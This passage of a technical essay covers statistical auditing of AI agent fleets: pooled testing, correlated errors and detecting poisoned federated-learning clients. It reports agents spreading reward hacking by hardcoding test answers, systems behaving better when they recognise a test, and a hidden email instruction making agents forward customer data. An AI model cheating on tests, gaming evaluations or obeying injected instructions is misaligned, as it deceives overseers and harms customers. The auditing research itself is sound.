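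An auditor without past results can first estimate the number of failing agents by testing ten random pools of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 agents. If pools of up to about 64 agents test negative and larger ones test positive, roughly ten agents are failing. One series gives only a crude estimate, but the auditor can improve it by repeating the series with new random pools.

The first results of the main audit can also show that the bound is too low. In a division into 20 pools of 50, about 8 pools should be positive if 10 agents are failing, and about 16 if 30 are. An auditor who runs one division first and sees 16 positives can switch to smaller pools for the remaining divisions.

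## What a pooled result says about one member

After the first round of pooled tests, the auditor has a result for every pool but not for any single agent. If the test is perfect, a negative result still clears every member of the pool, but a positive result shows only that at least one member is failing.

If agents fail independently, the probability for any one member of a positive pool is

P(failing, if its pool is positive) = p / [1 − (1 − p)^g],

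where p is the failing share and g is the pool size. With a failing share of 1% and pools of 11, this is 0.01/0.105, or 9.6%. That is slightly more than one in 11, because some positive pools contain two or more failing agents. An operator who shut down every member of a positive pool would therefore lose nine or ten sound agents for each failing one. In a pool of 50, the probability is only 2.5%.

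Real pools give similar figures. *Assessment of the Effective Sensitivity of SARS-CoV-2 Sample Pooling* (Cabrera Alvargonzalez, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 screening programme in Galicia, Spain, that processed 887,926 saliva samples. The programme's positive pools had 11 members on average, and 10.8% of those members tested positive individually.

The programme mentioned earlier that switched between pools of five and eight found a higher share of infected people in positive pools than the formula predicts. *Lessons from applied large-scale pooling of 133,816 SARS-CoV-2 RT-PCR tests* (Barak, Ben-Ami and colleagues, 2021) reports that 1,993 of the 10,936 people in positive pools of eight were infected, or 18%. The formula predicts 13% at the overall infection rate of 1.7%. The Jerusalem laboratory pooled samples as they arrived, so relatives and roommates often shared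 a pool, and infections were not independent.

### When the tests make mistakes

The next table shows the probability that an agent is failing, given each possible result in Dorfman's scheme, when pools contain 11 agents and 1% of agents are failing. The last column assumes that all errors are independent and that both pooled and single tests have the sensitivity (0.8) and specificity (0.95) used in earlier examples.

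| Results so far | Perfect tests | Tests with errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Pool negative | 0% | 0.23% |
| Pool positive | 9.6% | 6.2% |
| Pool positive, agent then passes its own test | 0% | 1.4% |
| Pool positive, agent then flagged by its own test | 100% | 52% |

A negative pool is almost as reassuring as a pass on a single test, which would lower the probability that an agent is failing to 0.21%. But an agent that passes its own test after a positive pool is more likely to be failing than an untested agent, even though Dorfman's scheme records it as sound. If all 11 members of a positive pool pass, there is still a 27% chance that at least one is failing.

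In Galicia, 136 of the 4,863 positive pools were false alarms. The laboratory retested those pools and their members, and every result was negative. Cabrera Alvargonzalez and colleagues attribute the false alarms to a deliberately low threshold for calling a pool positive. An auditor could likewise rerun both the pooled and the individual tests before treating a positive pool as a false alarm.

With these error rates, Dorfman's scheme finds a failing agent with probability only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because both tests must detect it. *Pooling of coronavirus tests under unknown prevalence* gives the general rule that the scheme's sensitivity is the square of a single test's.

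The squaring rule assumes that the pooled test is as likely to detect one failing member as several. Daon, Huppert and Obolski (2021) checked this in *An accurate model for SARS-CoV-2 pooled RT-PCR test errors*, using data from a study that tested every member of every pool, whatever the pooled result. The pooled test missed 24 of the 66 pools with one infected member (36%) and five of the 62 pools with two or more (8%).

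They propose instead that each infected sample has its own chance of turning the pool positive. In the example, this raises the probability of finding a failing agent from 64% to 66%. When 10% of agents fail and each pool has four, the probability is 68%. The differences are small with these error rates, but they reflect a drawback of pooling. It saves the most tests when failures are rare, which is also when a failing agent is most likely to be alone in its pool and escape detection.

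### Dilution

A failing member may be harder to detect in a large pool because the other members dilute its signal. Barak and colleagues measured this dilution directly in pooled COVID-19 tests. The usual laboratory test, PCR, copies the virus's genetic material in cycles, roughly doubling the amount each time. If one of eight samples in a pool is infected, the mixture has an eighth of that sample's viral concentration, so the test should need three more cycles to detect it. They found an average of 2.9. Their test stopped after 40 cycles, so they expected a pool of eight to miss a single infected sample that needed more than 37 cycles when tested alone.

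In *Dorfman pooling enhances SARS-CoV-2 large-scale community testing efficiency* (2023), Burtniak, Hedley and colleagues built pools with exactly one infected sample each and counted how many pools tested positive. Weak samples here are those that needed more than 30 cycles when tested alone.

| Pool size | Infected samples detected | Weak samples detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.9% | 91.7% |
| 8 | 97.9% | 92.3% |
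| 16 | 83.8% | 40.0% |
| 32 | 81.6% | 30.0% |

No pool of any size missed a strong sample. The experiment had only 38 pools of 32, so the 95% interval for that size is wide, from 66% to 92%.

Cabrera Alvargonzalez and colleagues estimate a much higher sensitivity, 98.6%, for pools of 32, using a test that looks for three of the virus's genes. They calculated it from a statistical model instead of building pools. The model relies on the amounts of virus in infections that the programme had found, and the programme found infections only in pools that tested positive, so the model probably includes too few of the weak samples that pools tend to miss. The model also suggests that looking for more genes limits the loss of sensitivity. In pools of 20, the estimate is 99.1% with three genes and 95.2% with one.

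Dilution may also explain the pattern that Daon and colleagues found. A pool with several infected members is more likely to include a sample strong enough to make the whole pool positive. The laboratory then tests everyone in the pool and finds weak infections that dilution would otherwise have hidden. Barak and colleagues call these "hitchhikers".

They also retested 1,109 people from negative pools and found one infection, so 99.9% of the negative results were correct. This is not strong evidence that dilution did little harm, because most members of any pool were healthy to begin with. If the same infection rate held for everyone in the negative pools of eight, those pools would have missed about 5% of infections, with a 95% upper bound of about 19%.

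An AI judge that reads the records of ten agents together might similarly overlook a forbidden action that it would notice in one agent's record. If the pooled test's sensitivity in the running example fell to 0.4 while the single test's stayed at 0.8, Dorfman's scheme would find only 32% of failing agents. A negative pooled result would lower a member's probability of failing only from 1% to 0.66%.

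### Reporting pooled results to individuals

*Interim Guidance for Use of Pooling Procedures* (2020), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, sets rules for what laboratories tell people whose samples were tested in a pool. When a laboratory tests people to make decisions about them individually, it tells each member of a negative pool that they tested negative. The report must mention the pooling and explain its limitations. If a pool is positive or unclear, the laboratory does not give that result to the pool's members or to the health department. It tests each sample separately and reports only the individual results.

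The rule is stricter for surveillance, which measures how common an infection is in a population. Laboratories may give the totals to the institution that requested them, but they may not give anyone a personal result, even if the pool was negative. The Galician programme did inform individuals, but it reported "not detected" instead of "negative" and warned that infection was still possible.

An audit of AI agents could follow the same rules. The auditor would record an agent from a negative pool as "cleared in a pool of 11", along with the pooled test's sensitivity at that size. The auditor would not list an agent as suspect only because its pool was positive.

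### Estimating the failing share without identifying anyone

An auditor who only wants to know the failing share can skip the second round. A random pool of g agents is negative with probability (1 − p)^g, so if a fraction f of the pools is positive, the estimated share is

p = 1 − (1 − f)^(1/g).

If ten out of 100 pools of ten agents test positive, the estimated share of positive agents is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. In a large fleet, the standard error of this estimate is 0.33 percentage points, almost as small as if 1,000 agents were tested one by one. Running the same 100 tests on single agents would give a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

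The auditor can also calculate an upper bound on the share of agents that fail. If ten of 100 pools are positive, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability that a pool is positive is 16.4% at 95% confidence. Applying the formula to this figure gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the failing share of a large fleet. If the 100 pools together contain the whole fleet of 1,000, the bound is tighter, at 12 failing agents (1.2%), because 13 randomly placed failing agents would land in ten or fewer pools only 2% of the time.

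If the pooled test makes errors, the auditor first corrects the fraction of positive pools with the Rogan–Gladen formula. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected fraction is (0.10 − 0.05)/0.75 = 6.7%, and the estimated failing share drops from 1.05% to 0.69%. False alarms would distort a survey of single agents more, because at that failing share about nine in ten flags on single agents would be false, compared with fewer than half of the positive pools.

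With perfect tests, the pool results clear 900 of the 1,000 agents and leave each of the other 100 with about a 10% probability of failing. Even if every positive pool contains exactly one failing agent, there are ten billion possible lists of failing agents. If the auditor publishes only the total, a user of agent 417 does not know whether its pool was positive and can only go by the fleet's failure rate of 1.05%.

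The estimate also depends on members being assigned to pools at random. In Jerusalem, 9.3% of the pools of eight were positive, from which the formula gives an infection rate of 1.2%. The laboratory tested the members of those pools and found a rate of 1.7%. Infected relatives who share a pool produce only one positive result, so the formula counts too few infections. An auditor who pools agents by team or supplier could make the same mistake.

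### Pools of model updates

Pooling AI systems is less straightforward than pooling blood samples, but federated learning provides a working example. Several organisations, called clients, improve a shared model without giving each other their data. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them. A client's changes can reveal some of its data, so a technique called secure aggregation lets the server see only the combined changes. Secure aggregation also hides malicious clients that train on false data to corrupt the shared model.

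Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, applied group testing to this problem. In their main experiments, 15 clients belong to eight overlapping groups of four, and the server sees one combined model per group. It proceeds as follows:

1. It measures how well each group's model performs on a small set of test images.
2. It sorts the groups into clusters with similar models and similar performance. Groups in the best-performing cluster count as negative and all the others as positive.
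3. It estimates the number of malicious clients from the number of negative groups.
4. It calculates how strongly the eight results together point to each client, and excludes the clients that exceed a threshold.

In one experiment, malicious clients labelled pictures of horses as deer. With five malicious clients and no defence, the shared model mistook 38.4% of horses for deer. When the server ran FedGT's group tests once, in the fifth of 30 training rounds, the error rate fell to 5.3%. It would have been 3.7% if the server had known from the start which clients were malicious. Another version of FedGT, which excludes exactly as many clients as it estimates to be malicious, only lowered the rate to 18.6%, because the estimate becomes unreliable when few groups test negative.

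These results show that the method protects the shared model, but they are weaker evidence about any one client. Eight error-free tests can produce only 256 combinations of results, too few to distinguish the 3,003 possible sets of five malicious clients among 15. The threshold version also excluded honest clients, which lowered the model's overall accuracy to 76.5%, from 78.1% with no defence.

The tests were least accurate when honest clients differed from one another. On skin images divided unevenly among the clients, 19.5% of group results were wrong, compared with 9.2% on the set that included horses and deer. Some honest clients had such unusual data that their updates made the shared model worse, and the server could mistake them for malicious ones. With five malicious clients, excluding too many honest ones reduced overall accuracy from 60.3% to 54.9%.

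The server tested clients in groups mainly to protect their privacy. It could have run 15 single tests almost as easily as eight group tests, but single tests would have exposed each client's changes. Xhemrishi and colleagues show that their groups give a client as much privacy as secure aggregation among four clients. Larger groups would give more privacy but make malicious clients harder to identify.

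Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SMTFL*, use smaller groups and more rounds, putting clients into groups of three and regrouping them during training. If a group's combined changes make the shared model noticeably worse, all three members get a bad mark, and the server excludes clients that collect too many. They report that this locates malicious clients with over 95% accuracy and wrongly accuses no more than 5% of honest ones.

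The method works because honest clients are grouped with malicious ones only some of the time. If 20% of clients are malicious and the groups are random, an honest client shares a group with at least one of them in about 36% of rounds, while a malicious client is in a bad group every time. The paper assumes that malicious clients attack in every round. One that attacked in a third of rounds would get bad marks less than twice as often as an honest client and would be much harder to identify.

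### Conditions for pooling AI agents

Both federated-learning methods pool changes to a model during training. Little or no published work seems to pool deployed language-model agents. Tools for testing such agents usually examine one at a time. *AgentCheck* (2026), for example, runs a developer's agent with its real tools, alters one tool's response and compares the outcome with a normal run.

An auditor could pool the code changes of ten programming agents, run one set of software tests on the combined program, and clear all ten agents if the tests pass. This is justified only if a single faulty agent is enough to make the tests fail. A fault that crashes the program would do so, however many sound changes surround it. A fault that makes the program slightly slower may not, because improvements by the other nine agents could hide it. *AgentCheck* found that the main weakness across five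 agent configurations was silent errors in data, not crashes, so a joint test that detects only crashes could clear many failing agents.

The members must also not affect one another's results. Two code changes that each work alone may conflict, so that a pool of sound agents tests positive. One agent's change may also repair another's fault, so that a pool with a faulty agent tests negative. Unlike pooled blood samples, agents that work together may read each other's messages and copy or correct mistakes. The auditor can avoid this by running each agent separately and combining only the outputs, but if agents influence one another in normal use, separate runs will not show how they behave there.

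Even if both conditions hold, a negative pooled result does little to rule out agents that fail only occasionally. Suppose a failing agent does damage in 16% of its runs and the pool includes one run from each agent. A negative result then lowers the probability that a given member is a failing agent only from 1% to about 0.84%.

Pooling would also save less work than it does in medicine. A laboratory saves chemicals and machine time by testing a mixture once, but an auditor still has to run every agent. A person or an AI judge who reads ten agents' records together has just as much to read. Pooling saves the most when the joint check takes about as much work for ten agents as for one. Digital records usually show which agent did what, so the auditor may identify the failing one without a second round. The best reason to pool may be confidentiality, as in federated learning, for instance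 when several suppliers will allow an audit of their combined results but not of each agent's records.

Before relying on a pooled test, an auditor can repeat Burtniak and colleagues' experiment using AI agents, placing one known failing agent among sound ones to see whether the test detects it. If the test detects the failing agent in all of 59 independent pools, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses at most 5% of such agents at that pool size. The planted agents should include some with faint or occasional faults, since the test is most likely to miss those in a larger pool.

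## Systems that fail together

Most of the pooling formulas assume that agents fail independently. In a real fleet, agents can fail together because they share a faulty part, such as a model, a prompt template or a data source. They can also fail together because they influence each other, for example when one agent reads another's work and copies a mistake.

The upper bound from a random sample of individually drawn agents still holds when agents' failures are dependent. Dependence matters when the auditor tests agents in groups, combines several judgements of the same thing, or draws conclusions about agents that do not exist yet. It also matters when agents behave differently together than alone.

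### Effective sample size

Suppose an auditor averages n results that each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

An average of m independent results has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative:

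effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0 this is n, and with ρ = 1 it is one. For values in between, it rises towards 1/ρ as n grows, so at ρ = 0.2 even a million results are worth less than five independent ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that, for an average of raw errors, the formula is exact only if all the errors have the same variance, so it is an approximation for judges with different error rates.

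If the auditor samples whole groups, results are correlated only within a group, and the n in the bracket becomes the group size. Suppose the auditor picks ten teams at random from a large fleet and tests all ten agents in each. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2 within teams, the bracket is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 100 tests are worth about 36 independent tests. CDC's *Reliability of Estimates*, a guide to US health survey data, recommends putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, with a further reduction when there are few groups. Even without that reduction, the upper bound after 100 clean tests rises from 2.95% to about 8%. The 8% figure is somewhat cautious, since a beta-binomial model with the same correlation gives 5.5%. If every team passes or fails as a whole, the 100 tests are worth ten independent tests and the bound is 25.9%.

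A sample without failures can't show whether failures cluster, so the auditor has to take the correlation from earlier audits or assume a value. For the same reason, Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, had to leave out every simulated sample without failures when they estimated the correlation.

Their application was a check on records kept by community health workers in Rwanda. Supervisors wanted at most a 10% risk of passing an area where 25% of records were wrong, and at most a 10% risk of failing one where 5% were wrong. If they drew households individually, 20 visits were enough. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1 between households of the same worker, the supervisors needed 36 visits if they sampled only four workers and 136 if they sampled only two. The number of workers also had to be at least the correlation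 times the 20 visits, so with a correlation of 0.2 the supervisors needed at least four workers, however many households they visited for each. An auditor who tests only a few teams faces the same limit.

### Shared errors in language models

Agents that run on the same model can share many errors without interacting. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured this with Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to determine exactly. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions and expressed each error in powers of ten.

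When one model answered the same question twice, the correlation between the two errors was 0.906. Thirty answers from the model are therefore worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1 independent answers. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been independent and had no consistent direction, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

The correlation is high because each model is consistently too high on some questions and too low on others. On any one question, the copies' answers varied independently around the model's usual error, so the copies did not influence one another. More copies of a model therefore add little, but more questions help measure how good it is. Letting the copies debate didn't help much either. Three rounds reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left the shared error unchanged, so the increased agreement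 did not indicate greater accuracy.

Using different models helped somewhat. The correlation between their errors was 0.591, which makes thirty answers equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Mixed teams of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams that each used a single model, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model. All 15 models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the exact figures may differ for the models that companies deploy.

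Larger models do not necessarily err more independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

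This measure shows how similar two models' answers are when both are wrong. It doesn't show how often they are wrong on the same questions, which an auditor needs to know to calculate the effective sample size. Studies of LLM judges measure this directly. The nine judges in Kohli's study were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and at their average correlation of 0.39, no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. In that study, two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore reduces shared errors, but many remain.

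Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on people who depend on many systems at once. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent and random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of these applicants may have been correctly rejected as unsuitable, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

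### One shared cause or many separate faults

Dependence between agents' failures can make a test either more informative or less. For example, suppose two fleets each have 1,000 agents, and each agent has a 3% chance of failing. In the first fleet, all agents run on the same model, so they all fail if the model has a fault, and otherwise none do. In the second, each agent has its own settings and may have a fault independently of the rest.

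| | One shared cause | Separate faults |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failing agents | 30 | 30 |
| Probability that no agent is failing | 97% | Less than one in a trillion |
| Probability that all agents are failing | 3% | Practically zero |
| Untested agent fails, after one clean test | 0% | 3% |
| Untested agent fails, after one failed test | 100% | 3% |

If a fault has a cause shared by every agent, testing one agent shows whether the whole fleet has it. But if faults arise independently at a known rate, Mood's theorem applies, and testing other agents does not change the probability that agent 417 is faulty, however many are tested.

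Most fleets are somewhere in between. If a company uses several models, the auditor can look for faults in them by testing at least one agent on each. A random sample of 100 agents will almost certainly include any model used by 100 of the 1,000 agents, but it will miss a model used by only ten about a third of the time. One test per model is enough only if the outcome depends on the model alone. Different harnesses can change how easily an attack succeeds, so the auditor should test several agents per model.

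Tests of agents that share a model version provide little evidence about the next version. Suppose 100 agents on one version pass, and the company then replaces that version throughout the fleet. If failures depend only on the version, the 100 passes count as one observation of a clean version. Under Laplace's rule, the probability that the next version fails is then 1/3. An auditor who mistakenly counted each agent as a separate observation would estimate 1/102. Both figures assume a uniform prior, which is probably too pessimistic for an established supplier, but only a record of earlier versions could justify a figure lower than 1/3.

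Engineers who assess the reliability of conventional software make a similar distinction. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes methods that treat a replacement system, or an old system in a new environment, as a new situation. The assessor states a few beliefs about how the old record bears on the new situation, considers every prior distribution consistent with them, and reports the least favourable result.

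A trigger that the audit never tried causes the same problem, even if the fleet doesn't change. Suppose a certain hidden instruction in an email would make any agent running the model forward customer data. A hundred clean tests on ordinary emails provide almost no evidence about this fault, though a single test with the right email would reveal it. All 1,000 agents may then fail on the day someone sends such an email.

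The auditor should test different triggers when failures have a shared cause, and different agents when failures are specific to each agent. If the auditor doesn't know which kind to expect, giving each of 100 sampled agents a different trigger can catch some failures of both kinds. This design can still miss a fault that needs a particular combination of agent and trigger.

### Agents that copy one another

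Agents that rarely fail alone can fail together if they influence each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads between AI agents in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was faulty.

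Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents on this model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one programming problem, with the honest agents silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

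An average over the network describes neither group. At these two rates, the average would be about 10% if a fifth of the agents had a cheating neighbour and 30% if two thirds did. It therefore depends on how far the cheating has spread when the auditor measures it. Someone who relies on agent 417 learns more from knowing which agents' work it reads than from the fleet average.

The 44% and 2% may exaggerate the effect of neighbours, because the agents in the two groups could differ in other ways. The smaller experiments are stronger evidence of influence, since they changed only what the agents saw. The spread also depended on the task, as none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem, even though each network had a planted cheater. The network experiment involved thousands of agents, but those in the same network were not independent, so for questions about whole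 networks the sample size is closer to 12. Cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in clustered ones, but Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect such a difference.

Tests of isolated agents can miss this kind of failure. An auditor who restores each agent to a clean state and runs it alone would measure something like the 7%, but the same agents might cheat in almost every case once their shared record contains an accepted cheat. A fuller audit would also run each sampled agent with a planted record of other agents' work, including some bad work.

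Finding and rejecting a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. So switching off a failing agent may not be enough if others can still read its work. Vaid did not test whether deleting the work would help. Warnings about the faulty test did reduce cheating. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% where they stayed silent.

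Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. If the cases were independent, the upper bound on its rate of cheating in this situation would be 3.5%. But Vaid usually assigned 84 agents to 14 problems, with six agents on each. If agents on the same problem always behave alike, the sample is equivalent to only 14 independent cases and the bound is 19%. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a model's resistance in one setting may not carry over to another.

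### Pools that follow the clusters

If related agents tend to fail together, an auditor who uses pooled tests can run fewer of them by putting related agents in the same pool. Suppose the fleet of 1,000 consists of 100 teams of ten, and all ten failing agents belong to one team. With random pools of ten, Dorfman's scheme has between nine and ten positive pools on average and takes about 196 tests. With one pool per team, only one pool is positive and the total is 110. The Jerusalem COVID-19 laboratory benefited from this effect without planning to. Barak and colleagues suggest using what a laboratory knows about incoming samples to pool likely positives together.

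Clustering also lowers the counting limit, because fewer sets of failing agents are possible. Identifying ten failing agents that could be anywhere in the fleet takes at least 78 tests. If the auditor correctly assumes that the failing agents are exactly one whole team, there are only 100 possibilities and seven tests are enough. If the failing agents are actually scattered, the seven results will point to the wrong team or to none.

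Ravi and Shomorony (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Non-Adaptive Group Testing With Markovian Correlation*, make a less rigid assumption. They arrange the items in a line and assume that an item is more likely to be infected if the one before it is, so infections come in runs. Agents sorted by the date of their last update might show this pattern if some updates were faulty. For each pool, the tester selects random blocks of neighbouring items and draws random members from those blocks.

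For a given failure rate, the number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the average length of a run. If failing agents come in runs of five on average, the auditor needs about a fifth as many tests as for scattered failures. The design needs at most 1.44 times the theoretical minimum number of tests. This result assumes perfect tests, very few failures and a population that grows without limit, so the saving in a fleet of 1,000 could be smaller.

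The benefit was modest in simulations of realistic size. *Graph-Aware Group Testing with Locally Clustered Infections* (Li, Chai and Zhang, 2026) assumes that the tester knows only who is in contact with whom, and assigns people who are close in the contact network to the same pools. In its simulations, infections spread through networks of 1,000 people until up to 5% were infected, and each design used 500 pools in a single round. The next table shows how often each design identified every infected person when the same method was used to read the results.

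| Network | Each person joins each pool at random | Each person joins a fixed number of random pools | Neighbours pooled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world (mostly local links) | 61% | 80% | 80.5% |
| Ten communities | 19% | 46% | 55% |
| A few highly connected people | 14% | 45.5% | 54% |

Most of the improvement comes from putting everyone in the same number of pools, which requires no knowledge of the network. Pooling neighbours adds at most nine percentage points here, and with 200 simulations per design, a difference that size could be due to chance. An auditor with a reliable map of shared parts and contacts can use it to form pools, but should not count on needing far fewer tests.

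### Detecting dependence

The simplest check is to group the agents by a part they share and see whether failures vary more between groups than chance would produce. Suppose the auditor tests all 1,000 agents, in 100 teams of ten, and 30 fail. If failures were independent, the variance in the number of failures per team would be about 10 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.29. An observed variance of 0.8 would be 2.75 times as large. For teams of ten, this ratio equals 1 + 9ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation, so ρ is 0.19.

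*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies this comparison to five models that judge whether software packages are relevant to cryptography. The variance in the number of "yes" votes per package was 1.17, compared with 0.38 for independent votes, so the paper treats the five models as equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. The comparison probably overstates how many errors the models share, because good models should agree on packages that really are relevant. An auditor who checks graders this way should compare their errors, rather than their verdicts, on cases with known answers.

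Kohli's study also found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. To see how much correlation difficulty alone could explain, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty. None of 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation as high as the real one. An auditor can apply this test to a fleet by shuffling the team labels among agents that did equally hard tasks and counting how often the shuffled teams are as uneven as the real ones. The same check works for models, prompt templates and suppliers, with a Bonferroni correction if the auditor tries several groupings.

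These checks work only if the auditor has recorded which parts the agents share, which is hard to infer from the agents' outputs. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that reports alone cannot in general show whether they come from one source or several. Similar reports may rest on separate evidence, and differently worded ones may repeat the same document. In tests using more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent, a method that treated reports as independent became badly overconfident as the number of reports on a single source rose from 1 to 32. The share of its intervals that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%. A method that grouped reports by similarity responded strongly to changes in presentation but hardly at all when the number of sources quadrupled.

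Uneven failures also don't show whether agents share a faulty part or copy one another, since both produce clusters, but the auditor can separate these explanations by experiment. To check for influence, the auditor runs separate copies of the same agents, shows a planted mistake to a randomly chosen half and compares the failure rates. To check for a faulty part, the auditor prevents contact between agents and replaces the suspected part in half of the copies. If the influence is as strong as in Vaid's teams, ten copies in each half would almost certainly reveal it.

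## When audited behaviour differs from later behaviour

The bounds so far describe how agents behave on a test, but someone who relies on agent 417 needs to know how it will behave afterwards. The two can differ because the test cases are unlike the agent's real work, the agent recognises the test, or something changes after the audit. deVadoss simulates all three problems, using audits of 400 cases and a permitted failure rate of 5%. Like his study of small groups, these simulations are synthetic, so they show how each problem works but not how common it is.

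### Test cases that do not match the real work

Suppose agent 417 spends half its time on routine questions, where it fails in 1% of cases, and half on refunds, where it fails in 11%. Its overall failure rate is 6%, and the 400-test plan would pass it only 0.2% of the time. But if the operator declares that refunds are a fifth of the work, the auditor draws a fifth of the test cases from refunds. The failure rate on the test is then 3%, so the agent passes 46% of the time, and testing more cases makes a false certificate more likely.

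In deVadoss's first study, 500 invented deployments each handle eight kinds of case, with failure rates between 1% and 12%. Each operator can shift the mix of cases it declares towards kinds with failure rates of 5% or less, and chooses the declaration that benefits it most. In 421 of the deployments, the true failure rate is above 5%. The average chance that one of these 421 gets a certificate is 0.2% if operators are honest and 46% if they can misstate the mix without penalty.

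deVadoss's remedy is a scoring rule, a formula that compares a forecast with what happens. The regulator observes the agent's real cases, for instance through a cloud provider's logs, and scores the declaration against each one. For every kind of case, it takes the difference between the declared share and the outcome (1 if the case was of that kind, 0 if not), squares it and adds up the results. With a declared mix of 80% questions and 20% refunds, a question scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08 and a refund scores 1.28. Since the real mix is half and half, the average is 0.68. An honest declaration would score 0.5.

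The operator pays a penalty equal to the average score multiplied by a weight. The false declaration adds 0.18 to the score and 46 percentage points to the chance of a certificate, so it is no longer worthwhile once the weight exceeds about 2.5 times the certificate's value. The table shows how the weight, in multiples of that value, affects the simulated deployments. The last column covers only the 421 deployments that are over the limit.

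| Penalty weight | Honest declaration pays best | Average share of cases misstated | Chance of an unsupported certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 62% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38% | 33% | 34.2% |
| 2 | 62% | 15% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 82% | 3% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 88% | 1% | 0.2% |

Complete honesty is out of reach, because halving a small misstatement roughly halves the gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter. A small enough misstatement therefore usually still pays, and one simulated deployment needed a weight of 939 before honesty was the best choice. deVadoss argues that a regulator only needs to limit how much failure a misstatement can hide. He proves that the true failure rate exceeds the rate on the declared mix by at most

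½ × (highest − lowest failure rate) × √(kinds of case × value of certificate / penalty weight).

For agent 417 and a weight of 10, this limit is 2.2 percentage points, and quadrupling the weight would halve it.

The penalty as deVadoss writes it also charges honest operators. At a weight of 10, agent 417's operator would pay five times the certificate's value for a perfectly accurate declaration, and would do better not to apply. A regulator could fix this by refunding the score that a declaration matching the observed mix would have received. That amount does not depend on what the operator declares, so the refund leaves the incentive to be honest unchanged. An operator would still pay a penalty if its customers unexpectedly changed how they use the agent.

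### Systems that recognise a test

A representative set of cases can still mislead if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which software in the company's cars detected official tests and reduced emissions during them.

In deVadoss's second study, a system has a true failure rate p and recognises a share d of the test cases. Recognition lowers its failure rate on those cases by a fraction e, so the failure rate on the test is

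p × (1 − d × e).

He sets e to 60%. A system with a true failure rate of 6% then fails only 2.4% of tests if it recognises all of them. The table gives the probability of a false certificate for three true failure rates.

| Share of tests recognised | True rate 6% | True rate 8% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 8.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
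| 75% | 33.0% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 74.3% | 37.1% | 12.2% |

A larger sample again makes the error more likely. With 1,600 tests, a system that fails 6% of the time and recognises every test would get a certificate more than 99% of the time.

In a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This figure is evidence about d in deVadoss's formula, but the bias depends on d × e, so a system that recognises every test but behaves the same causes no bias.

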